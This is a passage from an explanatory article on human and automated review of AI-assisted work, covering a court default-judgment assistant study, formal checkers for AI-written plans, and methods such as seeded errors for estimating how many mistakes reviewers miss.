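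The researchers then tried combining the human and AI answers, for example by taking the more confident one. Across 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than relying only on the better of the two sources. The raters and the models made different mistakes, but their confidence was a poor guide to which was right.

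### Why an assistant helped with court files

A court can issue a default judgment, usually for the party that sued, when the other side doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 92 debt cases in which the company suing had requested a default judgment. The court had granted all 92 requests, including six in cases with defects that should have prevented a default judgment.

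The researchers built an assistant that marks whether a case meets each requirement and links its explanation to highlighted quotes and tables in the case file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Each student had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met each of seven requirements.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The published tables also allow a rough count of catches and false alarms.

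| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirements caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Met requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | About 144 | About 76 |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Six of the eight extra defects caught involved one requirement, that the company should not ask for more than it had claimed in its original complaint. The evidence that the assistant saves time and prevents groundless objections is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps people find defects.

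These results conflict less with Shi and colleagues' than they seem to. The law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but unaided students tended to do better on those items. Reviewers in both studies relied too much on wrong advice, but Shi and colleagues' reviewers received more of it. The court assistant alone was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, and beat unaided students on all seven requirements. Sonnet was right on only 65% of Shi and colleagues' questions, because the researchers had chosen material that models found difficult.

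The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. Law students could click through to a highlighted line instead of searching files that averaged 55 pages. Shi and colleagues' raters saw reasons or suggested answers from assistants that couldn't search for information. A reason can be convincing even when the answer is wrong, but a reader can check a quoted date against the contract. Neither study isolated the effect of the quotes, since the law students without the assistant had no AI advice.

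A planning assistant could link each step to a line in the lease, the staff list or the permit records, much as the court assistant does with case files. This should help reviewers catch false assumptions and unavailable resources. Missing steps are harder to catch because there is no line to quote. The court assistant could flag missing evidence only because lawyers had already listed what every case file must contain, and few workplaces have such a list for their plans.

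### What a formal checker can verify

Formal checkers such as VAL, a program that tests solutions to planning puzzles step by step, are a different kind of second reader. They work from an exact description of the starting situation, the possible actions and the goal, and can also track quantities, such as the free space on a server.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used such checks on AI-written plans for 50 tasks. The best combination of model and prompt produced a valid plan for 78% of the tasks that had a solution. Ten tasks had no solution, and the AI systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of their attempts. Formal methods can prove that no plan exists, which would help someone reviewing a tidy plan for an impossible job, such as the vaccination day with too few nurses.

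A checker's usefulness varies across the six kinds of substantive error.

| Kind of error | Can a formal checker find it? |
|---|---|
| Missing step | Yes, if a later step or the goal depends on it |
| False assumption | No, if the description contains the same assumption |
| Wrong order or dependency | Yes, if the description includes the dependency |
| Unavailable resource | Yes, if the description has the right quantities |
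| Ignored uncertainty | No, if every step has a fixed duration |
| Invented source | No, though a search of a library catalogue might |

Nearly every answer the checker gives depends on the description it receives. If somebody wrongly tells it that the café's lease allows cooking, it will pass a plan to open a kitchen there. The radiotherapy plans with the wrong margins failed in much the same way, because they met their goals for a target that somebody had entered incorrectly. Checking the plans against that target would not have exposed the mistake.

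Fatigue and persuasive prose don't affect a formal checker, so the errors it misses should overlap less with those a reader misses. That advantage disappears if the person who misunderstood the job also writes the description the checker uses. It would be sensible for the checker to test order and quantities while someone else compares the goal and the listed facts with the outside world.

### Estimating the errors that remain

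An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by seeding plans with known errors, as researchers do, and keeping a list of them. Suppose the reviewers find 6 of 10 seeded errors and 9 real ones. Their catch rate on seeded errors is 60%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the plans contained 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, and 6 remain.

The answer is only as good as the assumption that both kinds of error are equally hard to find.

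| Catch rate for real errors | Real errors in total | Real errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12 | 3 |
| 60%, the same as for seeded errors | 15 | 6 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |

Seeded errors are probably often easier to catch than real ones, since people can plant only the kinds of error they already know about. Gopan and colleagues used incident records, which is a good way to make seeded errors realistic, but those records contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

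Ten seeded errors are also too few for a precise estimate. With 6 found out of 10, the true catch rate could be from about 31% to 83%, so between 2 and 20 real errors might remain. With 60 found out of 100, the range for remaining errors would narrow to between 4 and 9. The organisation should also include some sound plans so that it can count false alarms.

An office can estimate the total number of errors from two readers' findings, without seeding any. Suppose the first reader finds 10 real errors and the second finds 9, including 6 of the first reader's 10. The second reader's catch rate then appears to be 60%, so the 9 errors they found again imply a total of 15, of which the two readers have found 13. But this method assumes that the readers' misses are unrelated. For the overlapping readers at the start of this section, it would give a total of about 62 errors instead of 100. They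 found 60 between them, so their office would think that two or three remained instead of 40.

Seeded errors avoid this problem because somebody has a list of them. If two readers separately review plans with 40 seeded errors, each might find 20, with 16 in common. The list would show that the second reader caught only 4 of the 20 errors the first one missed. The office could then try a second reader with different knowledge, or give the same one the staff list, and see whether they catch more of those 20.

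Amoei and colleagues propose a similar audit for hospitals, in which a clinician and an AI model diagnose the same cases separately. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. The model would still be right in 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, or 84%, compared with 92.5% if the errors were unrelated. A second reader can therefore be useful even when the overlap ratio is large, provided somebody can tell which of the two is right in the 140 cases where only one is wrong. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician.

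Seeded errors are also useful for training. The AAPM (2024), the American association of medical physicists, describes simulated errors as a way to practise when real ones are rare, since a physicist may check several plans before coming across a serious problem. Whoever plants the errors must remove them all before anyone carries out the plans.
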